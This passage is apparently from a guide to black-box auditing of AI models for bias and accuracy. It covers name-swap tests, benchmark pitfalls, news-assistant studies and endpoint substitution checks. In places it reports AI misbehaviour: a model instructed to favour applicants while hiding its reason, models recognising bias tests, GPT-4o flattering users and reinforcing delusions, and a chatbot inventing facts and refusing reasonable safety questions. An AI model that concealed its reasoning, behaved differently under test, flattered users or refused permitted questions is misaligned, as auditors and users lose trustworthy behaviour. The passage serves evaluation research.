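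The findings on writing formality and language fluency are more novel, since a conventional audit of race and gender would not have tested them. The effects of these attributes are also harder to isolate. In the paper's example, the casual letter asks for money to "relax and have some great times" on vacation, while the formal one describes a much-needed vacation that would allow the applicant's family to recharge. A lender might respond to the family or the need instead of the tone. The automatic check can miss such differences, and some flawed rewrites may have passed, according to the paper.

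To test the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden preferences. It missed the other six because the automatic reader classified the model as having cited the attribute. The method also does not test attributes that the first model never proposes.

A list of unstated influences can also omit the largest ones. In a follow-up hiring test, fluent English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the method excluded it because 79% of the responses cited it. Grok 4.1 Fast had few entries partly because it often mentioned demographic factors openly. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The filter can wrongly count such a remark as a stated reason and remove a real effect from the list.

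The paper's confidence intervals can also mislead. About a third include zero, even though every reported effect passed the much stricter paired test. This happens because the intervals come from a formula for two unrelated samples, which ignores the pairing. The same would happen with the bank's 1,000 letters, where a significant 3-point gap would have an unpaired margin of error of 4.4 points.

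### Results from newer models

Experiments on later models have mostly found smaller effects, but in simpler settings. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using 12 applications in each field under 40 names. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. The models shortlisted 56% of job applicants, and the rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded differences much larger than half a point in either direction.

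That is strong evidence against a gap of several points on these materials. It doesn't show that the effects Karvonen and Marks found have disappeared, because the prompts were minimal and older models had also looked fair in simple settings. The prompts contained no company description or quota, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning where they could. The twelve invented applications per field may also include few borderline cases.

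Vohra and Ravikiran also show how easily the design can go wrong. In one side experiment, the schedule accidentally gave applicants with Black names weaker applications on average, and their ratings were 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

When models ranked four candidates side by side, being listed first also helped a candidate about as much as the largest demographic effect in the study, or more. If the four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equal. When the models were then asked what the request was for, 89% of their answers described a test of fairness or bias. No answer did so for an application shown on its own. These results favour submitting the two versions of a pair separately, although a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

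*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 572 CVs from 11 occupations. Neither names nor explicit labels for gender, ethnicity and origin had a significant effect on average scores or ranks. But when the researchers resubmitted unchanged CVs, about 30% of the places on Luna's five-person shortlists and 18% of those on Sol's differed from the usual selection.

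Without that baseline, a single run of each version might have suggested severe discrimination, because adding a name or label pushed between 25% and 50% of Luna's top candidates off the shortlist. Most of these changes were probably ordinary instability, which can also hide a real effect. JEV, a specialised model that outputs nearly the same scores every time, showed significant demographic effects of less than 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. Effects that small would be very hard to detect in Luna, whose scores varied about eight times as much from run to run.

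### What a name stands for

A paired test on names shows that a model responds to names, but a name can suggest age, nationality, religion or social class as well as race or gender. In a hiring experiment, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues checked whether the names conveyed the intended race and gender by asking the models to state both for each applicant. The answers matched the intended groups more than 90% of the time in most cases. This confirms that the models could infer race from the names, but not that race changed their decisions.

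If race alone caused the differences in a model's answers, different ways of signalling it should give similar results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled the user's race through a first name, an explicit label, earlier conversations, or a question written in African American English. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

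The researchers also measured how each signal changed the answers compared with a prompt that had none. The changes for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the type of signal was the same, while the changes for different types of signal correlated at only 0.66 among users of the same race. Much of what looks like a response to race may therefore be a response to the presence of a name or to a style of writing. A null result for names is weak evidence of how the model treats someone who writes in dialect.

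Arcuschin and colleagues found a milder version of this problem for gender. Their hiring results include six formulations of the attribute, which changed pronouns, changed first names ("Neil" became "Neila") or added labels such as "male Director". Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women in four of the six, by 2.8 to 5.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reportable effect in only one. All the effects favoured women, but their size, and whether there was a reportable effect at all, varied with the formulation.

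Results are even harder to interpret when the paired applications differ in more signals. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, created male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five older models to estimate salaries in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior HR expert. When the prompt told the models to consider the entire profile, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. But the versions differed in more than names and pronouns, since a woman might be described as an "understanding" people manager and a man as a "technical" lead.

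When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models. Where that effect was detectable, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. The gap favoured men, whereas most of the interview experiments on models from 2024 onwards favoured women, so an auditor who tested only interview decisions might miss a disadvantage in pay.

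Testers can narrow down the possible explanations with further comparisons. To check whether the preference for Spanish speakers was a preference for people who know several languages, Arcuschin and colleagues added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and tested four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points in each model, while French and German had little consistent effect. This suggests that ethnic associations contribute to the preference, but none of the results remained statistically significant after the full correction for multiple comparisons.

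Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured members of alumni groups from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over members of groups from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges might also differ in perceived prestige, which could explain some of the preference. Their best evidence that race mattered came from editing the models' activations, which requires white-box access.

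### From matched pairs to real applicants

Matched pairs leave out the differences between real groups of applicants. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, could examine both because they had 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Each included a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. The researchers had models rate every candidate from 1 to 5. (The district itself, as far as they knew, did not use algorithms for this.)

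The first comparison used GPT-3.5's ratings of real applicants. The result depended on the rating that counted as a pass. If only a 5 counted, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. If a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often, and if a 3 was enough, the rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and the comparison could not separate bias in the model from differences in applicants' qualifications.

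For the paired experiment, the researchers created eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one chosen at random from a fixed list. The eight models tested generally gave women and minority candidates moderately higher ratings than men and White candidates. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, the study later grew to 11 models, and the differences were often only a few percentage points.

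GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interviews, added official guidance on discrimination, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. These checks support the teaching result, but they don't show that the model has the same preference in other settings. Gao and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3.5 favoured White and male applicants for entry-level jobs. The two studies used different applications and instructions, and possibly different releases of the model, so both results can be right.

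Gaebler and colleagues then removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, which changed the impact ratios very little. A system that removes these clues would always pass a name-swap test, because the two versions would be identical by the time they reached the model. But a statistical classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text, so the model could in principle do the same. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that group membership could also be recovered from résumés without names in an Australian setting, but cautions that this alone doesn't prove an effect on hiring decisions.

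The gap between groups of real applicants also depends on how their qualifications differ, so a paired test alone can't measure it. To estimate the gap when an employer uses the model, a tester needs the employer's actual applicants, instructions and pass mark, and information about what recruiters do with the model's recommendations.

### When a shift is unfair

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift that an attribute causes, and leave others to judge whether the shift is wrong. Few people would defend a shift in either direction based on a loan applicant's religion. A preference for formal writing is more debatable. A lender might defend it if people who write formally repaid more often, while a critic could reply that formality mainly reflects schooling. Repayment records could show whether the lender's prediction was right, but not whether it would be fair to refuse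 someone for writing informally.

Opinion is less clear-cut on the preferences for women and minority candidates than it was on the older pattern. Gao and colleagues argue that favouring either group violates the basic requirement of equal treatment. Others might think that the same record represents a greater achievement for a person who faced discrimination, and that this justifies a small advantage. In the journal version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues hypothesise that the preference came from training intended to correct bias. Confirming this would explain the preference but would not show that an employer ought to keep it.

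## Tests of accuracy against known answers

Accuracy is easier to test than fairness when the tester has the right answers, because the tester only has to count matches. Suppose the bank's model also answers customers' questions about loans, and it gets 900 of a tester's 1,000 questions right. Its accuracy on those questions is 90%, but that score may be a poor guide to what a particular customer can expect.

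### Accuracy by partition

An overall score can hide poor results for one group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions come from self-employed customers, and the model answers 60% of these correctly and 93% of the rest. Its overall score is 90%, and it would rise by only about 3 points if the model did as well for the self-employed as for other customers.

The remedy is to report accuracy for each class along with the number of questions in it, because small classes give imprecise results. The 95% margin of error is about 2 points for the overall score but nearly 10 points for the self-employed.

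*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a factual test that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs on commercial models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score and led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came 16th overall but seventh in science, so a buyer who chose by overall rank could easily pick the wrong model for a specialised job.

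A tester who compares many topics will find some low scores by chance. The original test averaged 143 questions per topic. With that many questions, a model that was 40% accurate in every topic would typically score about 31% on its worst topic and about 49% on its best. The tester should therefore write new questions on the weakest topic and retest the model before reporting a problem. Jackson and colleagues published a sample of 600 questions, or about 14 per topic, and warn readers not to rely on it for results by field or topic.

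Breaking scores down by category also can't reveal a weakness in a category that the test leaves out. All the questions in *AA-Omniscience* were in English, and many came from American and British sources, so the results couldn't show whether a model was less accurate in other languages.

Combining several tests into an index can hide a weakness in the same way. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor on an index of coding ability. Most of the decline came from a 14-point drop on one component, where the new model was more likely to leave out key facts.

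### What the score is divided by

The instructions in *AA-Omniscience* tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then sorts the replies into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the right answer is 24.8, a reply of "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

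$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate excludes the questions that the model answered correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 4.6% of all questions.

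The same calculation works for other models, because the test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, lists Claude Fable 5.2 with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. The last column below shows how often a model was wrong when it gave an answer, excluding partially correct answers.

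| Model | Correct, % of all questions | Wrong, % of all questions | Hallucination rate, % | Wrong, % of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57 | 13 |

The accuracy of Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Fable 5.2 can be calculated from the published scores. Because those scores are rounded, Fable's hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Throughout that range, Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Fable in accuracy, so it scored between 65% and 79%, and between 12% and 20% of its answers were wrong.

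Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable is well ahead on the net score, which gives the harm of a wrong answer the same weight as the benefit of a right one. If the harm is more than about three times the benefit, Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes Fable, and above about four times, Gemini 4 Argon overtakes Carbon. A bank that must compensate customers for wrong advice might reasonably prefer a model that often answers "I don't know".

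The hallucination rate is sometimes confused with the share of all questions answered incorrectly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Under that definition, right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total, which is impossible. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the model answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly.

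Calling a wrong answer a "hallucination" is also an interpretation. Artificial Analysis describes the hallucination rate as a tendency to guess, but a model may instead be repeating a false statement it learned in training, and the tester sees the same output in both cases.

A strict pass mark can make a model look worse than most readers would expect. Surge AI's GDP.pdf tests whether models can answer questions about long professional documents. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it has 100 documents and 1,275 marking criteria, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2%. If each task had the average number of criteria and the model met each one independently, that score would require meeting about 92% of the criteria. The 33% is the relevant figure for someone who needs a flawless report, though the 92% may be more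 useful to someone who plans to check and correct the draft.

### Questions the model has seen before

A model can score well because its training data included the test questions, a problem called contamination. If a model would otherwise get 60% right but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the questions, it scores 70% ($0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.60 = 0.70$). An outsider can't search a closed model's training data for the questions.

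A test is contaminated when the model has learned the test's own questions and answers, because its score is then no longer evidence that it knows similar facts the test doesn't cover. Learning the facts from public sources is not contamination, since a test of knowledge is meant to measure that learning.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was a standard test of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training.

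A tester can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on public and private questions, since a model that has memorised the public ones should do better on them. On the current version of *AA-Omniscience*, the net scores of 86 models were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. This is limited evidence against contamination, because Artificial Analysis made the comparison when it launched the new version, before developers had much chance to train on newly published questions. For the original version, Jackson and colleagues also chose the public questions so that models would score about the same on both sets. If the company did so again, the small gap mainly shows that the selection worked. A gap that appeared later, especially in one model's scores, would be more informative.

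Comparing a model's accuracy on the public and private questions would reveal only a large effect from contamination. With the original 600 public and 5,400 private questions, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points. A model with 60% accuracy would gain about that much on the public set by memorising a tenth of its questions. Even a clear gap could arise only because the public questions were easier, so a black-box tester who suspects contamination can seldom prove it.

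Testers usually keep questions private so that models can't be trained on them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* reports using 3,000 private questions in the current version of its tests. But testing a closed model means sending the questions to its provider, which could keep them even though it never receives the answer key. Writing new questions for every test avoids this, but then a change in score might reflect a change in the questions' difficulty.

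In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its general index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model (one whose weights are public, or soon will be) widened from 3 points to 12. This may be because open models had been doing well on tests they had already seen, or because the revision also replaced several tests with harder or different ones.

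### Faulty answer keys

An answer key is an oracle, and it can be wrong. OpenAI's other complaint about SWE-bench Verified was that many of the automatic checks it audited rejected correct solutions, even though it had asked software developers to screen the problems in 2024. In the terms of the first section, the checks were incomplete and raised false alarms.

Errors in an answer key limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. If 5 answers in a key of 100 are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 98% must have matched at least three of the wrong answers, which is good reason to suspect that it had seen the key. Differences between leading models are also hard to interpret near the limit, because they may depend on how each model responds to the questions with wrong answers in the key.

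Errors in a test's questions or answer key matter most for a model that rarely answers wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the original *AA-Omniscience* and 4% on the revised version. Its wrong answers fell from about 7.5% of all questions to 2%, while the hallucination rate of GPT-6 Astra hardly changed. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting faulty questions could explain Argon's improvement, since a cautious model's few recorded errors may include right answers that the key rejects. But the company doesn't say how many questions it corrected, and the other changes may have contributed.

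A tester who can't check every answer in the key can start with questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Experts can then decide which answer is right. This finds questions where the models are right and the key is wrong, but it misses those where both have the same wrong answer. Checking a random sample of the remaining questions gives an estimate of how many such errors are left.

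### Changed wording and changed numbers

A model may answer one version of a question correctly and a reworded version incorrectly. In the experiments by Salimian and colleagues, adding a related sentence greatly changed how often one model gave an unbiased answer, and answers to factual questions can also depend on wording.

Suppose a published test question asks for the total interest on a loan of £5,000 at 6% for three years. A formula gives the answer for any amount, rate and term, so a program can write hundreds of versions with known answers. If the model does much better on the published numbers than on new ones, it may have memorised the original answer. The new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder, so the tester should compare versions that are equally hard to calculate.

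When a test asks each question in several versions, the share of questions with every version answered correctly is worth reporting beside the average score. The average alone doesn't show whether a model always fails on some questions or occasionally fails on all of them. With five versions of every question, a model that scores 80% might get all five right for 80% of the questions or, if each answer has an independent 80% chance of being correct, for only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$. Customers could learn to avoid the weak topics in the first case but could not predict the errors in the second.

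Some accuracy checks need no answer key. AA-Symmetry, one of six tests in Artificial Analysis's index for models that make decisions, checks whether a decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded. It also checks whether the answer reverses when the question is negated. A model that answers "yes" both when asked whether an applicant qualifies and when asked whether the applicant fails to qualify must be wrong once. Like other metamorphic tests, these checks can't replace an answer key, because consistent answers can all be wrong.

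### Models as graders

Even when the answer key is correct, a grader has to decide whether "about £950" matches "£954". *AA-Omniscience* uses a language model as the grader. Jackson and colleagues compared four candidates and chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades agreed best with human grades, but they don't report how often it was wrong.

Their instructions to the grader also contradict themselves. In one example, "100.2 million" is correct where the key has "100 million", because the two agree to the precision of the key. In another, "28.1 million" is only partially correct where the key has 28, because it gives more detail than the key. In a third, a height of 1.75 metres is acceptable where the key has 1.73. These cases may be rare, but two careful graders could follow the instructions and give different grades.

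As with judges of bias, a grader's false alarms matter most when real errors are rare. If a grader marked 2% of correct answers as incorrect, these false alarms would make up a quarter of the errors recorded for Gemini 4 Carbon but less than a tenth of those for Claude Opus 5.5.

To check the grader, people can regrade a random sample of answers. By the zero-failure rule, 300 grades without a mistake would rule out an overall error rate above about 1%, but not a higher rate for one language or topic.

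Using a panel of judges can also reduce grading errors. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work listed by Artificial Analysis, uses three judges to check each document against a set of criteria. If three judges each made independent mistakes 10% of the time, a majority would be wrong in 2.8% of cases. Language models probably share many mistakes, though, so a real panel's error rate would be higher.

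### Repeated runs and changing services

Repeating a test reduces the effect of random variation, but it doesn't make the questions more representative. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) includes a test with 25 questions about very long documents. Raising the number of runs from 10 to 25 cut the average margin of error from 4.7 to 2.6 points. The company calculates that margin from the variation between runs, so it applies only to accuracy on those 25 questions. NIST distinguishes this benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Suppose a model always answered 70% of such questions correctly and always failed the rest. Every run of the same 25 questions would give the same score, but a different 25 could easily give a score 18 points higher or lower.

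The company also corrected the answer keys for two questions, which made up 8% of the test. Running the test more times would not have reduced the error caused by the wrong keys.

The small set is adequate for its main purpose, comparing companies that run the same open model, because every company gets the same questions. Artificial Analysis ran its own copies of six models and compared them with 103 commercial services, 24 of which scored significantly lower. One service cut off long answers, so its copy of GLM-5.3 got only 7.6% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 63.6% for the reference copy. Other services produced less reasoning or mishandled requests to use outside tools.

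A published score needs a date and a setting, because a model's name alone doesn't identify what was tested. An outside tester can't run a reference copy of a closed model, so they can only repeat the test over time and compare the results. If the score falls, they won't know whether the provider changed the model, the service around it or the computing time it allows. Scores can also vary with settings that customers control. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

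### Whether the questions measure what they claim to measure

A test can have private questions, a correct answer key and a reliable grader and still measure the wrong thing, which researchers call a failure of construct validity. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. They found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined the ability being tested, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

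*AA-Omniscience* shows how much a test can differ from actual use. Jackson and colleagues chose its six fields partly because they account for 44% of American wages. This suggests the topics matter, but lawyers and engineers spend little of their time recalling isolated dates and numbers. Models also take the test without the search tools that many people use at work. Jackson and colleagues reply that a model needs some knowledge to search well. That is plausible, but it means the score is an indirect measure of how the model would perform with those tools.

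The questions are also deliberately hard. The developers tried them on models from many companies to make sure the final set was difficult enough. The error rate is therefore not an estimate of how often a model would be wrong about ordinary questions, as is also true of tests that seek out failures. The instruction to admit ignorance may also make the model more cautious than it would be in a conversation with a customer.

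In longer tasks, a document can satisfy every item on a marking list and still contain an invented fact. Harvey LAB-AA therefore also checks the work against its source documents and gives no credit if it finds a serious invention. If the bank's model writes letters, its test needs a similar check, since a letter could state the right interest rate and also promise a payment holiday that doesn't exist.

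The bank could make a more relevant test by drawing a random sample of its customers' questions and having experienced staff write the answers. An outside tester usually has to invent the questions, and may unknowingly make them clearer than customers do. For example, a customer might ask what happens "if I pay it off early" without saying which loan they mean. The model should ask which one, but a test that accepts only a single figure would mark the question as unanswered.

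## Observation of deployed services

Instead of inventing questions, testers can collect ones that people have asked and put them to the app that people use. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC did this for news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

### News answers from four assistants

The project team chose 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity these questions in 14 languages, using default settings. Journalists at the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

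45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy, including that of quotations (20%), and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant issue, % | Sourcing, % | Factual accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 |

The last column comes from counts in the study's appendix and leaves out the separate question about quotations. Gemini did worst overall but had the fewest answers with significant factual errors. Most of its problems were citations that were missing, wrong or didn't support the text, so it got the news wrong far less often than the 76% figure might suggest.

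The 45% also isn't an estimate of how often people receive a faulty answer about the news. It gives the four assistants equal weight, although some have far more users than others, and without Gemini it would be 34%. The margin of error would be about 2 points if the 2,709 answers were independent, but they came from only 30 questions. The share of answers with a significant issue other than sourcing ranged from 9%, for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup, to 48%, for whether Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 questions could easily have changed the 45% by a few points.

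The team preferred topics that many of the broadcasters had covered, and did not choose questions to make the assistants fail. It had to settle the list well in advance, which excluded most developing stories. Assistants are known to struggle with those, so the study may understate errors on breaking news. The broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that normally keep some assistants from reading their articles, which probably helped the assistants. However, each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. Few people ask for news that way, and the request may have caused some of the sourcing problems.

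The graders knew the subject well, but their employers had a stake in the result, because the assistants compete with them for readers and sometimes misquote them. Project teams checked every issue that a journalist had marked as significant. This would have removed some false alarms, but it was not designed to find serious errors that the journalists had missed.

The BBC had published a smaller study in February 2025. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The assistants may well have improved, but the second round also had fewer fast-moving stories. By the time the EBU results came out in October, ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5, so the ChatGPT figures described a service that most users no longer had.

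### A road safety chatbot in Singapore

A business that runs a chatbot can arrange a much larger test. In Singapore's 2025 assurance pilot, the testing firm Verify AI examined a multinational insurer's public chatbot, which gives advice on safe driving. The testers saw only the chatbot's final answers. The AI Verify Foundation's case study calls this "no-box" access and reserves "black box" for testers who also see output probabilities, which is another reason to check what an audit means by its label.

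The chatbot searches a public document of about 200 pages and passes what it finds to a language model, but the testers did not know which one. They sent the chatbot 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 questions that went beyond the document, and 50,000 attacks meant to provoke harmful or forbidden answers. Language models wrote many of the questions and judged nearly all of the answers, and people checked the models' judgments. Because the chatbot stopped answering after ten questions in a row, these 160,000 queries would have required at least 16,000 conversations. Verify AI spent about 38 hours on the project and the insurer about 8, and the commercial models used to write test cases cost less than £1,000.

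Verify AI found that the chatbot frequently invented facts and often refused reasonable questions about safety. Many of the apparent errors in its accuracy scores were refusals. The case study gives no rates for either problem and no result for discrimination, although that was on the list of risks. It is therefore useful mainly as evidence that outsiders can run such a test, and at what cost.

With 10,000 ordinary questions, random error would be at most about 1 percentage point. A bigger uncertainty is whether questions that a language model wrote from the document resemble those drivers ask. The testers also used a staging copy of the service, so the results apply to the public website only if the two behave alike.

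### Faults without an address

Verify AI had trouble explaining the invented facts because it could not see which passages the chatbot's search had retrieved. Most closed services are similarly hard to diagnose. Besides a model, they can include hidden instructions (the system prompt), filters that block some inputs or outputs, a search engine, and routing software that decides which model answers. A tester who sees only the final answer can show that the service failed, but usually not which part caused the failure. Gemini's faulty citations, for example, could have come from the model, the search or the software that attaches links.

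A bank that buys access to the model behind the Gemini app and connects it to its own documents has a different system from the app. Gemini's 72% rate of sourcing problems therefore does little to predict how the bank's system would cite its lending rules. This difference may not matter to someone who only uses the app.

### The app and the programming interface

Most of the experiments in earlier sections used an API because programs can send thousands of requests through it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how well such results carry over to the apps. Between March and May 2026, they asked seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions from nine benchmarks, both in the app and through the closest matching API. They turned off memory and search where they could, started a new chat for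 every question, and sent each prompt to the app and the API within seconds of each other so that an update in between was unlikely.

On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and answers were slightly more consistent from run to run. For a model that gets 90% right through the API, a drop of that size would mean a third more wrong answers. The benchmarks with significant differences included BBQ, a test of social bias, so the problem affects measurements of bias as well as accuracy.

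Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding leaked system prompts and changing the temperature and reasoning settings, but this did not reliably close the gap. They can't say what caused the gap, since providers don't disclose exactly which version of a model answers in the app. Most of their questions came from a set that other researchers had chosen as especially informative about ability, so the gap might be smaller on ordinary questions.

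A tester cannot estimate an app's score by subtracting a fixed amount from the API score, because the difference between the two can vary by model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. With GPT-4o, harmful behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the ChatGPT app. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. OpenAI had described both API models in its documentation as a way to evaluate the app's behaviour. Each condition had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, but the researchers found a large difference for GPT-4o whichever grader's scores they used.

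### Do two endpoints serve the same model?

An endpoint is an address to which programs send requests. A tester may want to know whether a reseller's endpoint serves the advertised model, or whether an endpoint serves the same model as it did last month. Comparing a few answers won't settle either question, because a model that samples its output can answer the same prompt differently each time.

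Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated it as a statistical question. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from a trusted reference and from the suspect endpoint, then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. Let $\bar{k}_{PP}$ be the average count for two reference answers, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ for two suspect answers, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ for one of each. The test statistic is

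$$\hat{D} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}.$$

If both endpoints have the same distribution of answers, a mixed pair should be as similar as any other, and $\hat{D}$ should be close to zero. Suppose the three averages are 12, 13 and 10, so that $\hat{D} = 5$. The tester can shuffle the labels "reference" and "suspect" 1,000 times and recalculate $\hat{D}$ each time. If only 8 of the shuffles give 5 or more, chance is unlikely to explain the result ($p \approx 0.01$).

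In simulations, the researchers quantized models or added watermarks (statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written). With an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected these changes at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Of these, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

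Differences in wording may not matter to users. Some endpoints with very different outputs had similar accuracy on programming problems. The audit also depended on the weights Meta had published. For a closed model, the only available reference is usually the provider's official API or a sample saved earlier.

Later work has focused on resellers, which can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure facts near the limit of the advertised model's knowledge. On such questions, a model often gives the same answer every time, even when it is wrong, while other models answer differently. The tester records the official model's answers, repeats the questions to measure how often those answers change, and then puts the questions to the reseller.

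Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer to about 3 of 224 questions, or 1.3%. To be cautious, the method uses the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, about 4.4%, and flags a reseller whose disagreement rate is significantly above that. One reseller passed with a rate of 5.4%, and the method flagged two others with rates of 13.4% and 43.8%.

The method detected all 155 substitutions that replaced a model with one that was cheaper or in the same price class, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. When Fang and colleagues varied the system prompt, temperature and use of retrieved documents, it detected all 60 substitutions, again without false alarms, while the 2024 test raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. The 2024 test checks whether two endpoints produce the same distribution of text. A new system prompt changes that distribution even if the model stays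 the same, so the test is poorly suited to detecting a change of model.

Checking GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in the experiments, cost about $0.67 per audit. Preparing questions for six leading models cost $7.07 in total, and testers can reuse the questions until the official model changes.

Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 resold endpoints, six of which claimed to serve Claude models. After further trials, their test had produced no false alarms in 44 comparisons, which by the zero-failure rule is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, 28 audits would produce about two false flags, so the seven are probably not all mistakes. A flag shows that an endpoint's answers differ from the reference but does not identify the cause.

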